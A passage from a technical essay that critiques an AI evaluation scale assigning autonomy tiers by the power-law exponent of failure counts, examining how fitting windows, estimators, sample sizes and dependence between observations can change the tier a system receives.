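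| Exponent α | Mean failures, with a maximum of 100,000 | Improvement on blind search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind search) | 50,000 | none |
| 1.0 | 8,700 | 6 times fewer |
| 1.5 | 316 | 160 times fewer |
| 1.9 | 19.5 | 2,600 times fewer |
| 2.1 | 7.5 | 6,600 times fewer |

The monkey at the typewriter, which the assumption was designed to exclude, is a more awkward case. Suppose the monkey picks one of 100,000 possible texts at random each time, without remembering which ones it has tried, so it can fail any number of times. Its chance of success is 1 in 100,000 on every attempt, so its failure counts follow the coin-tossing distribution with a very small chance of heads. The mean is 99,999 and the variance is about 10 billion. Both are finite, so the monkey meets the mathematical condition for the Autonomous Level. A fit to the counts between 10 and 100 would give an exponent near 0 and place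 the monkey at the Limited Level, which is plainly correct. This placement results from the line being nearly flat and doesn't depend on an infinite moment.

We can treat the Sun as infinitely far away because the angle between a light source's rays shrinks with distance, and at the Sun's actual distance it is already too small to matter to anyone measuring a table. Norton, in *Infinite Idealizations*, describes a similar situation in physics. Some properties of a system settle down to stable values when it has very many parts, so physicists can closely approximate them by letting the number of parts go to infinity. But Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, also warns that the imaginary infinite system can have unexpected properties, and may then fail to represent the real one.

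At α = 1.9, the mean failure count keeps growing as the maximum number of failures increases, but so slowly that a mean of 1,000 would require a maximum of about 3 × 10^20. Just above the cut point at α = 2, the mean does settle, but too slowly to be useful. At an exponent of 2.01, a power law with no maximum has a mean of 101. With a maximum of 100,000, the mean is only 11, and getting halfway to 101 would take a maximum of about 10^30. In a real test limited to 100,000 failures, systems at 1.99 and 2.01 would therefore have means of 12 and 11, while the theory gives infinity and 101.

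Philosophers have argued about a similar case for three centuries. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay even $25 to play. The chance of winning at least a given amount is roughly inversely proportional to that amount, which corresponds to an exponent of 2, exactly at the cut point. If the bank has about a million dollars, it can cover only 20 tosses and the game is worth about $20. With a billion dollars, it is worth about $30.

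The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses several replies to the objection that no bank could offer the game. One is that an idealized game can be interesting even if nobody will ever play it. Another, by Hájek and Nover, treats the game as the limit of a series of shorter games. The full game is worth at least as much as each of these, and their values grow without bound, so it is worth any finite price. These replies are reasonable for a game defined to have no limit, but they don't help an evaluator whose model has a finite vocabulary.

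Finally, whether failures are affordable depends on the price of an attempt. If a wrong answer costs a tenth of a cent, the system with an exponent of 1.9 wastes about two cents per task. If each attempt is a chemical synthesis that costs $10,000, a system with an exponent of 3.1 that always fails at least once wastes about $19,000 per task, even though it falls in the scale's Autonomous tier.

### A better average with a lower label

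Even if the exponent does determine when a mean or variance is infinite, the argument still assumes that a system with an infinite mean or variance can't work alone. That assumption doesn't account for how often the system fails.

Ash and Birch are two hypothetical coding assistants. Ash solves 99% of its tasks on the first attempt. On the remaining 1%, its failure counts follow a power law from 1 to 100,000 with an exponent of 1.9 and average 19.5, so it averages about 0.2 failures per task overall. Birch never succeeds on the first attempt, and its failure counts follow a power law over the same range with an exponent of 3.1, for an average of about 1.9 failures per task. Ash fails less on average, but its exponent puts it at the Limited Level, while Birch's puts it at the Autonomous Level.

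If every failure costs the same, Ash is almost ten times cheaper to run. It is also safer if nobody checks the first answer, since that answer will be wrong in one task out of a hundred for Ash and in every task for Birch. There is therefore little reason to require supervision for Ash rather than Birch.

Making Ash more accurate wouldn't move it out of the Limited Level if the exponent on the tasks it fails stayed at 1.9. With an endless tail, the mean over those tasks is infinite, so the overall mean is infinite too, even if Ash fails only one task in a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same oddity about the St. Petersburg game, where even a tiny chance of getting to play has infinite expected value.

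### When long runs matter more than the average

Birch is the better choice in some situations. Nordhaus, an economist writing about climate change, argues that standard analysis may fail when catastrophic outcomes combine with "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are more common than usual. He adds that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. An AI system that controls a power grid might make a few bad adjustments without much harm, but a thousand in a row could black out a country. The average number of bad adjustments would then be the wrong measure.

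Here is how often the two assistants would have runs of various lengths:

| Failures on one task | Ash, per million tasks | Birch, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 or more | 1,260 | 7,940 |
| 100 or more | 158 | 63 |
| 1,000 or more | 20 | 0.5 |

Ash has fewer runs than Birch of any length up to about 46 failures, and more of them beyond that. It is about 40 times as likely as Birch to fail 1,000 times on a task. Ash also does worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If harm grows with the square of that number, Ash's average harm per task is about 2,600 units and Birch's is about 14. Birch is the better choice in such cases, as the labels suggest.

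But even here, the exponent isn't enough to identify the safer system. If Ash failed on one task in 10,000 instead of one in 100, then in a million tasks it would have about 0.2 runs of 1,000 or more failures, fewer than Birch, but its exponent would still be 1.9. Comparing the two also requires knowing how often each fails at all and how many failures amount to a disaster.

The Survival Game originally included the second of these numbers. Zhan and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which the members of a species enter a room one at a time to answer a question, and each wrong answer kills the member who gave it. A species with N members survives if one of them answers correctly before all N are dead. The researchers then removed N from the test because people would disagree about the right value for tasks other than survival.

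They are right that people would disagree, but the answer depends on N, the size of the species. A failure measure that states the budget of attempts keeps this dependence. A species of 10 that answered questions like Ash would die out on 0.13% of them, compared with 0.79% if it answered like Birch. For a species of 1,000, answering like Birch is safer, with extinction on 0.00005% of questions compared with 0.002% for Ash.

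## How the fitting window and the fitting method change the exponent

Ash and Birch are invented, so their exponents are known exactly. For a real system, an evaluator has to estimate the exponent from a limited range of failure counts. Both the range and the estimation method can move the estimate across a cut point.

Zhan and colleagues use the range from 10 to 100 because the points on their plots lie close to a straight line there. Below 10 the points follow a curve that gets steadily steeper, and above 100 they scatter. The window is sensible for describing the middle of the plot, but inferring an infinite mean from the fit requires assuming that the line continues beyond 100 at the same slope.

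### One distribution at three levels

The curve below 10 is a reason to doubt this assumption. If the slope is still increasing at 10, it may keep increasing beyond 10, only too slowly to notice within a single window. The lognormal distribution does exactly this. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows the bell curve, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Suppose a system's failure counts are lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 2, and treat them as continuous for simplicity. Then

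ln p(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x)²/8

A power law has no squared term, so its slope is the same everywhere. Here the slope changes with x, and the exponent that a very narrow window around x would give, the local exponent, is

local exponent = 1 + (ln x)/4

This is 1.58 at 10 failures, 2.15 at 100, 2.73 at 1,000 and 3.30 at 10,000. It passes 2 at about 55 failures and 3 at about 2,980.

An evaluator fits a straight line to part of this curve, with equal weight along the logarithmic axis. Because the curve is a parabola on these axes, the best line has the same slope as the curve at the middle of the window. The window from 10 to 100 failures has its middle at about 32 and gives an exponent of 1.86, which puts the system at the Limited Level. A window from 100 to 1,000 gives 2.44 (Capable), and one from 1,000 to 10,000 gives 3.01 (Autonomous).

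Every power of x also has a finite mean under the lognormal. With these settings the mean of x^m is e^(2m²), so the mean failure count is 7.4 and the variance is about 2,900. By the Survival Game's definition the system is at the Autonomous Level, so the first two windows give the wrong label.

The size of the benchmark limits which windows an evaluator can use. Out of 10,000 tasks, this system would have about 1,140 failure counts between 10 and 100, about 100 between 100 and 1,000, and 3 between 1,000 and 10,000. An evaluator with a much larger benchmark could use a later window and would place the same system at a higher level.

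This also affects the projection to 10^26 parameters, which relies on exponents fitted between 10 and 100. If the failure counts of language models curve as the lognormal does, moving the window would be enough to reach an exponent of 3 without adding parameters. Zhan and colleagues' results don't settle whether the counts curve this way, but the steepening below 10 is what one would expect if they did.

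### Least squares and maximum likelihood

The evaluator also has to choose how to fit the exponent. The older method, least squares, works on the plotted histogram. For each failure count k in the window, let u be ln k and v be the logarithm of how often k occurs. The method finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points, and the exponent is minus its slope:

α = −Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / Σ(u − ū)²

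where ū and v̄ are the averages of u and v.

Maximum likelihood works on the failure counts themselves. If the n counts in the window are x₁ to xₙ, and the window runs from a to b, the logarithm of the probability of the data is

ln L(α) = −α · Σ ln xᵢ − n · ln[a^(−α) + (a+1)^(−α) + … + b^(−α)]

A computer tries different values of α and keeps the one that makes this largest. For a continuous power law with no upper limit, Clauset and colleagues give a formula that needs no search:

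α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

This formula is wrong for a window with an upper end. An evaluator who discards every count above 100 and then uses the formula is treating the missing long runs as evidence that long runs are rare. On a window from 10 to 100, the formula gives 2.28 when the true exponent is 1.9, which moves the system from Limited to Capable. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) gives the correct version for continuous data with an upper limit and notes that it has no explicit solution, so a computer has to search for the maximum there too.

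The methods also differ in which part of the window most affects the exponent. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, about 56% of the counts between 10 and 100 are below 20, so maximum likelihood depends mostly on the low end. The range from 10 to 20 takes up 30% of the logarithmic axis. If the evaluator fits a line with one point for each whole number, that range contains about a ninth of the points, so the line depends mostly on the high end.

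For a true power law these differences hardly matter when there are plenty of data, because the slope is the same everywhere. For the lognormal system they do matter. The table shows what each method would give with unlimited data:

| Window | Line, equal weight along the axis | Line, one point per whole number | Maximum likelihood within the window | Maximum likelihood with no upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
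| 10 to 100 | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 2.01 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.48 | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.93 | 2.97 |

In the first row, three methods put the system in the Limited tier and the fourth puts it in the Capable tier. In the last row, fitting a line puts it in the Autonomous tier, while maximum likelihood puts it in the Capable tier.

Zhan and colleagues don't name an estimator for their fits, but they report R², the share of the variation in the plotted points that the fitted line accounts for. R² normally accompanies least squares, so they probably fitted a line to the histogram.

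### Recovering a known exponent

Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law that starts at 1 with an exponent of 2.5, then estimated the exponent with each method to see how far off the estimates would be. The last column below adds the level that each estimate would give an AI system.

| Method | Estimated exponent | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the histogram | 1.5 | Limited |
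| Line through the histogram, with bins that widen in proportion to x | 1.5 | Limited |
| Line through the cumulative curve, built from the histogram | 2.37 | Capable |
| Line through the cumulative curve, without bins | 2.57 | Capable |
| Maximum likelihood, formula for continuous data | 4.46 | Autonomous |
| Maximum likelihood, formula for whole numbers | 2.49 | Capable |

The same data can therefore produce any of the three labels, depending on the fitting window and method. Some of the estimates were wrong by far more than their stated errors, which were never larger than 0.1.

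The histogram estimate is too low because the tail is sparse. Among 10,000 numbers drawn from this power law, on average about 24 equal 10 and only 0.07 equal 100. Usually none equals 100, and since zero has no logarithm, that point drops out of the plot. Occasionally one does, and its point is about thirteen times higher than it should be. The points that remain in the tail are therefore too high, which makes the fitted line too shallow.

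In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen repeated a similar experiment 50 times with a true exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the whole histogram gave an average estimate of 1.59, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50. Fitting a line to only the first five points also gave 2.50, but the estimates varied almost three times as much as those from maximum likelihood.

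This last result partly supports the Survival Game, because the problem comes from the sparse tail and Zhan and colleagues leave out everything above 100. Their writing tests count failures for every word, which could also easily give them enough data to fill the window, so the exponents for writing are unlikely to be off by close to a full unit. The risk is greater on a small benchmark, where the window itself is sparse. In the experiment by Clauset and colleagues, even 10,000 counts were too few to fill the range from 10 to 100.

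The figure of 4.46 comes from a different mistake, treating whole numbers as if they were continuous. The error is largest when the window starts at 1 and shrinks as the starting point rises. Clauset and colleagues find that the continuous formula is accurate to about 1% only when the window starts at around 100. If it starts at 10, a true exponent of 2.9 comes out as about 3.1, enough to move a system from Capable to Autonomous. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula removes most of the error for windows that start at 6 or higher.

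### Where the window begins and ends

Clauset and colleagues also tested the effect of starting the window in the wrong place. They generated 5,000 data sets of 2,500 values each from a distribution that follows a power law with an exponent of 2.5 above 100 and bends away gently below that. They then estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, using different assumed lower bounds. The average estimate was accurate with a bound of 100. It moved away from the true value slowly as the bound rose above 100, because fewer data remained, and quickly as the bound fell below 100.

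With unlimited data from the same distribution, their formula gives an exponent of about 2.36 if the assumed bound is 50 and about 1.93 if it is 20. An evaluator who assumed a bound of 20 would conclude that the mean is infinite, although the tail has an exponent of 2.5.

Many analysts choose the bound by looking for the point where the plot becomes straight. Zhan and colleagues seem to have chosen 10 in this way. Clauset and colleagues consider this too subjective and propose a rule. For each candidate bound, the analyst fits the exponent by maximum likelihood and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

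D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

S(x) is the cumulative distribution of the observed values above the bound, and P(x) is the cumulative distribution of the fitted power law. The analyst then keeps the bound with the smallest D. If the bound is too low, the power law doesn't match the data and D is large. If it is too high, so few values remain that chance fluctuations make D large. In tests, the rule worked well when at least about 1,000 observations lay in the power-law part.

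Later work is less favorable to the rule. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) studies how the rule behaves in very large samples. According to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, that study shows that the rule produces larger errors in the exponent than the ordinary Hill estimator and tends to set the bound too high. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports a remaining bias in fits to networks. For a system like the lognormal one, setting the bound too high raises the exponent, so the error would favor the system.

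The rule also does not specify the upper end of the window. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) proposes a method that chooses both ends. If only the lower end has to be chosen, one can take the widest window in which the power law passes a statistical test, but when both ends can vary, several separate windows can pass, each with its own exponent. When the data consist of a shallow power law followed by a steeper one, one of the paper's two selection rules tends to choose the shallow part, which would favor the lower label if the data were failure counts.

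These choices have changed exponents for real data too. For family names, Newman's exponent was 1.94, but Clauset and colleagues got 2.5 with their own methods. For visits to websites, the exponent fell from 2.40 to 1.81. With a cut point at 2, family names would move to the upper tier and websites to the lower one. For citations of scientific papers, earlier researchers had reported exponents of 2.5 and 2.9, but Clauset and colleagues found 3.16, which is above the cut point at 3.

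### Why a high R² isn't enough

Zhan and colleagues support their window with R² values very close to 1 and call the fit "near perfect". But a straight line fitted to the lognormal system's curve between 10 and 100 also has an R² of 0.998, and the curve stays within about 11% of the line. In the two later windows, R² is 0.999. An evaluator could therefore obtain exponents of 1.86, 2.44 and 3.01 from one system, each with a nearly perfect R².

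R² is high because the probability falls so far across the fitting window. The lognormal probability falls by a factor of about 70 between 10 and 100, and any line with roughly the right downward slope accounts for nearly all of that drop. Clauset and colleagues point out that a low R² would be evidence against a power law, but that analysts rarely get a low value, whatever the true distribution.

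They recommend a goodness-of-fit test instead:

1. The analyst fits a power law to the data and calculates the distance D between the two.
2. She generates a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, each as large as the real one.
3. She fits a new power law to each artificial data set and calculates its distance in the same way.
4. She counts how often an artificial distance is larger than the real one. This share is the p-value.

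Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less, because data from a real power law would rarely fit this badly. The third step is necessary because a fitted curve is always closer to its own data than a curve chosen in advance. Standard tables for D don't correct for this, so tests that use them reject too few power laws. Goldstein and colleagues used simulations to calculate a corrected table.

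The distance means little without the number of observations. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) fits power laws to five measures of how groups of language-model agents work together, such as delegation and revision. It reports exponents from 2.16 to 2.71, all with narrow confidence intervals, and treats distances of 0.035 to 0.051 as a sign that the fits are reliable. But in the table by Goldstein and colleagues, only 10% of 500-observation samples from a true power law have a distance above 0.026. The narrow intervals suggest well over 1,000 observations in each tail, and with that many, distances this large would be evidence against a power law.

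Passing the test also doesn't establish a power law. Clauset and colleagues tried it on samples from a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, almost the same as the one above, and from an exponential distribution, which has a far thinner tail. With 100 observations or fewer, the test typically didn't reject the power law in either case.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the power law directly with a rival. The analyst fits both distributions to the same data and adds up

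R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

where p₁ is the power law and p₂ the rival. A positive R favors the power law, and a negative one favors the rival. She then compares R with the size of its chance fluctuations, because a value near zero could easily have had the opposite sign. In that case the test is undecided, which is useful to know. For a window such as 10 to 100, she would have to fit both distributions to that range alone.

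Clauset and colleagues applied both tests to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the goodness-of-fit test, including net worth and visits to websites. The likelihood-ratio test ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law had failed there too. Clauset and colleagues conclude that power laws and lognormals are extremely difficult to tell apart without a very large data set. Telling them apart for the lognormal system above would take several thousand failure counts between 10 and 100, and only about one task in nine produces such a count.

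This is a serious problem for the labels, because a lognormal always has a finite mean and variance.

### When the power law is only approximate

With enough data, a goodness-of-fit test will detect even tiny departures from a power law. Few evaluators would expect failure counts to follow one exactly, so the counts from a very large benchmark could fail the test even though a straight line describes them well enough for practical purposes. The evaluator then needs to summarize a curve that is only roughly straight, and maximum likelihood is no longer the obvious choice.

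In *Power-law Distributions in Information Science*, Milojević (2010) recommends logarithmic binning for such cases. The analyst groups the values into ranges of equal width on the logarithmic axis, for instance ten between 10 and 100 and ten between 100 and 1,000. For each range, the analyst averages the number of observations per whole number, counting those that never occur as zero, and then fits a line to the averages by least squares. This reduces noise in the tail and gives every part of the window the same influence.

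In one example, Milojević simulated data with an exponent of 2 for values up to 50 and 1.1 for larger values. The ordinary plot looked like a single power law with a scattered tail, but the binned plot clearly showed the bend. Maximum likelihood gave an exponent of 1.84, which fit the smaller values well but the tail badly. A line through the binned points gave 1.49 and stayed fairly close to the data throughout. A line through the unbinned points gave 0.55, which fit neither part of the data.

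For a scale based on infinite moments, there is a reason to favor binning, because those moments depend on the largest values and maximum likelihood gives those values little influence. But some forms of binning are unreliable. In the experiments with a known exponent of 2.5, fitting a line to logarithmically binned data gave Clauset and colleagues an exponent of 1.5 and Goldstein and colleagues 1.78. Milojević agrees that maximum likelihood is better if the data do follow a power law.

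Binning would be most useful for the Survival Game above 100 failures, where the points scatter. This scatter can hide a steady trend, and binned averages might show whether the line continues, steepens or flattens. Milojević found such a trend in the number of papers per author for about 294,000 nanotechnology authors. The ordinary plot looked roughly like a power law, but the binned points curved slightly along their whole length, and a lognormal curve fitted them much better than a straight line.

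The evaluator can also move the window and check how much the exponent changes. *Extracting effective scaling exponents in finite-size hyperuniform systems* (2026), a physics paper, points out that the fitting error measures only how close the points are to a straight line, not how much the exponent depends on the ends of the window. Its method calculates both for every candidate window and selects one where both are low. This works if a stable window exists. The lognormal system has none, because doubling both ends always raises its exponent by 0.17.

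*Novel Kuramoto model with inhibition dynamics modeling scale-free avalanches and synchronization* (2025), a study of bursts of activity in networks of neurons, instead reports the exponent's dependence on the window as an uncertainty. The researchers vary the window and take half of the largest difference between the resulting exponents as the uncertainty. For the lognormal system, fitting a line gives an exponent of 1.69 on the window from 5 to 50, 1.86 from 10 to 100, and 2.04 from 20 to 200. An evaluator using this method would report 1.86 ± 0.17, which includes the cut point at 2.

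## How many observations a tier label needs

Even with a suitable window and estimator, a fitted exponent depends partly on chance, because another set of similar tasks would have given different failure counts. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For maximum likelihood on a tail with no upper end, Clauset and colleagues give it as approximately

σ = (α − 1)/√n

where n counts only the observations in the tail.

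### The chance of a wrong label

Suppose a system has a true exponent of 2.1, which puts it at the Capable Level, and the evaluator has 100 counts in the tail. The standard error is 0.11, so if she repeated the test many times, 95% of her estimates would lie between about 1.88 and 2.32, and about 18% would fall below 2 and put the system at the Limited Level. Two identical copies of the system, tested on separate sets of tasks, would get different labels about 30% of the time.

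The Survival Game's window ends at 100, which makes the estimate less precise, because a slope is harder to judge over a short range. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* gives the standard error for a window from a to b, with r = a/b:

σ = (1/√n) · [1/(α−1)² − r^(α−1) · (ln r)² / (1 − r^(α−1))²]^(−1/2)

For the window from 10 to 100, this raises the standard error in the example from 0.11 to 0.17 and the chance of a wrong label from 18% to 28%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming the estimates follow a bell curve around the true exponent.

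| Counts in the fit | α = 2.1, no upper end | α = 2.1, window 10 to 100 | α = 2.9, no upper end | α = 2.9, window 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| 100 | 18% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| 500 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

A system in the middle of the Capable Level is much easier to label. At α = 2.5, 100 counts give the wrong label only about 1% of the time, even in the short window. But if the true exponent is exactly 2, about half of the estimates will be above the cut point, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds.

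Estimating the exponent α with a 95% interval of ±0.1 requires about 465 tail observations at α = 2.1 and about 1,700 at α = 3.1. If the data are limited to values from 10 to 100, the requirements rise to about 1,170 and 2,090.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using bell-curve error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Here the bell curve is only slightly off. For a tail with no upper limit, it gives 18% for 100 counts at α = 2.1, while an exact calculation gives 16%. For 50 counts at α = 2.9, it gives 36%, while the exact calculation gives 38%.

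Very small samples also give estimates that are too high on average. The average estimate from n counts is 1 + (α − 1) · n/(n − 1), so with 10 counts, a system whose true exponent is 2.9 gets an average estimate of 3.11, which is in the Autonomous range. The estimate has an infinite mean with only one count in the tail and an infinite variance with two.

### Strong systems leave little data

A system that solves 95% of 1,000 tasks on the first attempt leaves 50 failures. If the counts for those failures follow a power law that starts at 1 with an exponent of 2.5, only one or two will reach 10. A system that solves half of the tasks on the first attempt and has an exponent of 1.5 would leave about 108 counts between 10 and 100.

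The stronger system would need about 65,000 tasks to get 100 counts in that window, and more than 900,000 for an interval of ±0.1. So as systems improve, a fixed benchmark gives less precise estimates of their exponents. The evaluator can switch to harder tasks, but then she is estimating the exponent for those tasks instead.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of 136 basic tasks, called seeds, that are easy for people. People working without tools solved the seeds 90.8% of the time. A system that did equally well would produce only 12 or 13 failures. With an exponent of 2.5, the expected number of failure counts of 10 or more would be below one.

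### What the rules of thumb cover

Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 observations for a reliable exponent, and say this gives an accuracy of about 1% in their examples. The 1% must refer to the error in the average estimate. With 50 counts and a true exponent of 2.5, the average estimate is 2.53, about 1% too high, but the standard error is 0.21. Fifty observations therefore keep the bias small but are far too few to label a system near a cut point.

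Their other figure, the 1,000 tail observations mentioned above, applies when the start of the tail must also be estimated from the data. The 95% system would need about 630,000 tasks to produce that many counts of 10 or more. The standard error formula treats the start of the tail as known, so it leaves out the uncertainty in estimating it. Clauset and colleagues recommend a bootstrap to include that uncertainty. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the original values, with replacement, and re-estimates both the start of the tail and the exponent. After about 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimates measures their uncertainty.

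Small samples also can't reliably distinguish a power law from alternatives such as the lognormal. In the likelihood-ratio test, the total evidence grows in proportion to the sample size n, while its chance fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n, so the fluctuations dominate at small n. Clauset and colleagues generated samples from a power law and a lognormal, and misclassified many moderate-sized samples when they used only the sign of the log-likelihood ratio. When they allowed "undecided" as a third answer, wrong classifications fell to a few per thousand. The Survival Game has no "undecided" option, so it assigns every system a level, however few counts the system has.

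Large samples can also mislead if the power law begins far out in the tail. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated a family of distributions that is common in finance and approaches a power law slowly. One had a true exponent of 2.8 in the convention used here, and therefore an infinite variance. With 10,000 draws, the usual way of reading the Hill estimator gave about 3.85, well inside the Autonomous range. Only fits to fewer than the 50 largest values came close to 2.8. When the true exponent was 2.95, a line fitted to the far tail still gave 3.02 with 100 million draws. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) studied the same family and concluded that the Hill estimator needs at least a million observations.

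Nobody knows whether the failure counts of AI systems approach a power law this slowly, or at all. But an evaluator couldn't detect slow convergence from the standard error. An estimate of 3.85 from the 300 largest values would have a standard error of about 0.16, so the evaluator would feel safe ruling out an exponent of 3.

### Words from one document

The Survival Game's writing tests may not solve the shortage of data, even though almost every word after the first thousand gives a failure count. The standard error formula assumes that the counts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the next, but words in the same document share an author, a subject and a style. A chemistry paper full of unusual compound names may produce many high counts, while a book of standard contracts produces very few.

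Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, used artificial data to measure the effect of dependence between observations. They generated 100,000 values that followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5 between 1 and 1,000, but made each value depend on the previous one. Values had to be about 407 positions apart to be independent, so the sequence was equivalent to about 245 independent observations. An analyst who used 100,000 as the sample size in the formula would get a standard error about 20 times too small.

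If the same ratio applied to a system with a true exponent of 2.1 and an unbounded tail, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.003 when the real one was 0.07. She would consider a wrong label practically impossible, but the chance of one would be about 8%.

Dependence also distorts the goodness-of-fit test. In the same experiment, the test rejected the power law almost every time, even though the data followed one by construction. So if word counts from a few long documents fail the test, the power law may still be correct. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) says the assumption of independence fails in virtually every case of interest in this field.

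How much a set of documents is worth depends on how similar the counts within each document are. Within a given window, the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the data only through the average of ln x. If each document supplies m counts to the window, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of two counts from the same document, the standard formula for clustered data gives

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

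If 100 documents have 100 counts each, and counts in the same document have a correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 counts carry as much information as about 1,680 independent ones. Making every document ten times longer raises this only to about 1,960, while doubling the number of documents raises it to about 3,360.

The evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ, because she can resample whole documents:

1. She draws documents at random, with replacement, until she has as many as she started with, and keeps all the counts from each one.
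2. She fits the exponent again, including any choice of window that depends on the data.
3. She repeats this about 1,000 times and records how often each tier comes up.

If resampling the documents gives one tier 700 times, another 300 times and the third never, a single label would hide a lot of uncertainty. The method needs a reasonable number of documents, since resampling three or four of them gives little information about other documents.

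When a system attempts each task several times, the evaluator should resample whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when corrected for this kind of grouping. If the standard error triples, 900 answers give only as much precision as 100 independent ones. Variants of a question should also be kept together, so the natural unit to resample in *Humanity's First Exam* is the seed.

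For a single long sequence, Gerlach and Altmann shuffle the values and repeat the analysis on smaller samples of different sizes. The relevant result is the one whose sample size equals the effective number of independent observations. If that number is unknown, the analyst can still see how strong the dependence would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Tests of whether a moment is finite

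Instead of estimating an exponent, the evaluator could test directly whether the mean or variance is finite. Trapani (2016), in *Testing for (In)Finite Moments*, proposes a test that assumes the moment is infinite unless the data provide enough evidence against it. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The analyst calculates the moment from the sample, such as the average of x², and rescales it so that the unit of measurement doesn't matter. Call the result M.
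2. She draws random numbers from a standard bell curve and multiplies each by the square root of e^M.
3. She counts how many of the products are below 1. If M is huge, the products are so spread out that almost exactly half of them are. If M is moderate, the share is clearly above half.
4. If the share is too far from half to be a coincidence, she concludes that the moment is finite.

Because of the random numbers, two analysts with the same data can reach different conclusions.

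Trapani tried the test on simulated samples of 100 to 100,000 observations to check whether the fourth moment, the mean of x⁴, was finite. On data from Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails, the test recognized a finite moment more than half the time with at least 500 observations. When the true exponent was exactly at the boundary, the test too often called an infinite moment finite in small samples. For data from a power law, this error became less frequent only at about 1,000 observations. When observations were dependent, the test made this error far too often unless Trapani first removed the dependence.

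Other tests start from the opposite assumption, that the moment is finite. One by Fedotenkov, which Trapani describes, compares the moment's value in the whole sample with its value in a smaller part. According to *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020), the test's accuracy falls quickly for higher moments. The starting assumption matters most when data are scarce, because then neither test is likely to reject its own. An evaluator who treats a failure to reject as an answer would then conclude that the same system's moment is infinite using Trapani's test and finite using Fedotenkov's.

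These tests also depend on rare, very large values. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) points out that Trapani's test needs extreme values in the sample to make the moment diverge. An evaluator who stops every task after 100 failures removes those values, which makes the test more likely to find that the moment is finite.

More data can't fully solve this problem. Suppose one system has a finite mean failure count, and a second behaves identically except on one task in 100,000, where its failure count follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5. The second system's mean is infinite. But a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks will include no unusual tasks 99% of the time, and the two systems will then produce the same data. A test that wrongly classifies the second system's mean as finite at most 5% of the time can therefore correctly classify the first system's mean as finite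 at most about 6% of the time. A larger benchmark doesn't remove this limit, because the unusual tasks could be rarer still.

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, trace results of this kind back to Bahadur and Savage, who proved in 1956 that no useful test can tell a zero mean from a nonzero one if every distribution is allowed. A useful test therefore has to restrict the distributions, and Trapani's test does so by assuming that the tail is close to a power law. An evaluator who doubts that assumption can't use the test to check it.

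Even a finite mean can be impossible to estimate without such a restriction. If a system fails 10 million times on one task in a million, those failures add 10 to its mean, but a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of missing them. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) uses a similar distribution, with one common value and one rare, extreme value, to prove a limit on what can be learned about a mean from a sample.

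*Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) proves that no test can reliably tell whether a quantity has finitely or infinitely many possible values, but notes that the problem disappears when an upper bound is known in advance. The Survival Game's ranked lists have such a bound, so no test is needed.

Trapani cautions that the test is meant to gauge the size of a sample moment rather than its behavior at infinity, and so to help researchers decide whether moments are "small enough" to treat as finite.

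## How the exponent depends on the tasks and on what counts as an attempt

Even when measured without error, an exponent depends on which tasks the evaluator chose and what she counted as one attempt, as well as on the AI system.

### Exponential on each task, a power law across tasks

Suppose a system attempts the same task repeatedly, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the single-attempt success rate. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k. This falls exponentially with k, so a single task of this kind can't produce a power law. But researchers often find a power law when they average over many tasks.

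Schaeffer and colleagues examined this puzzle using Pythia, a family of small open language models. In data that Brown and colleagues published in 2024, each model made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, but the average across problems followed a power law.

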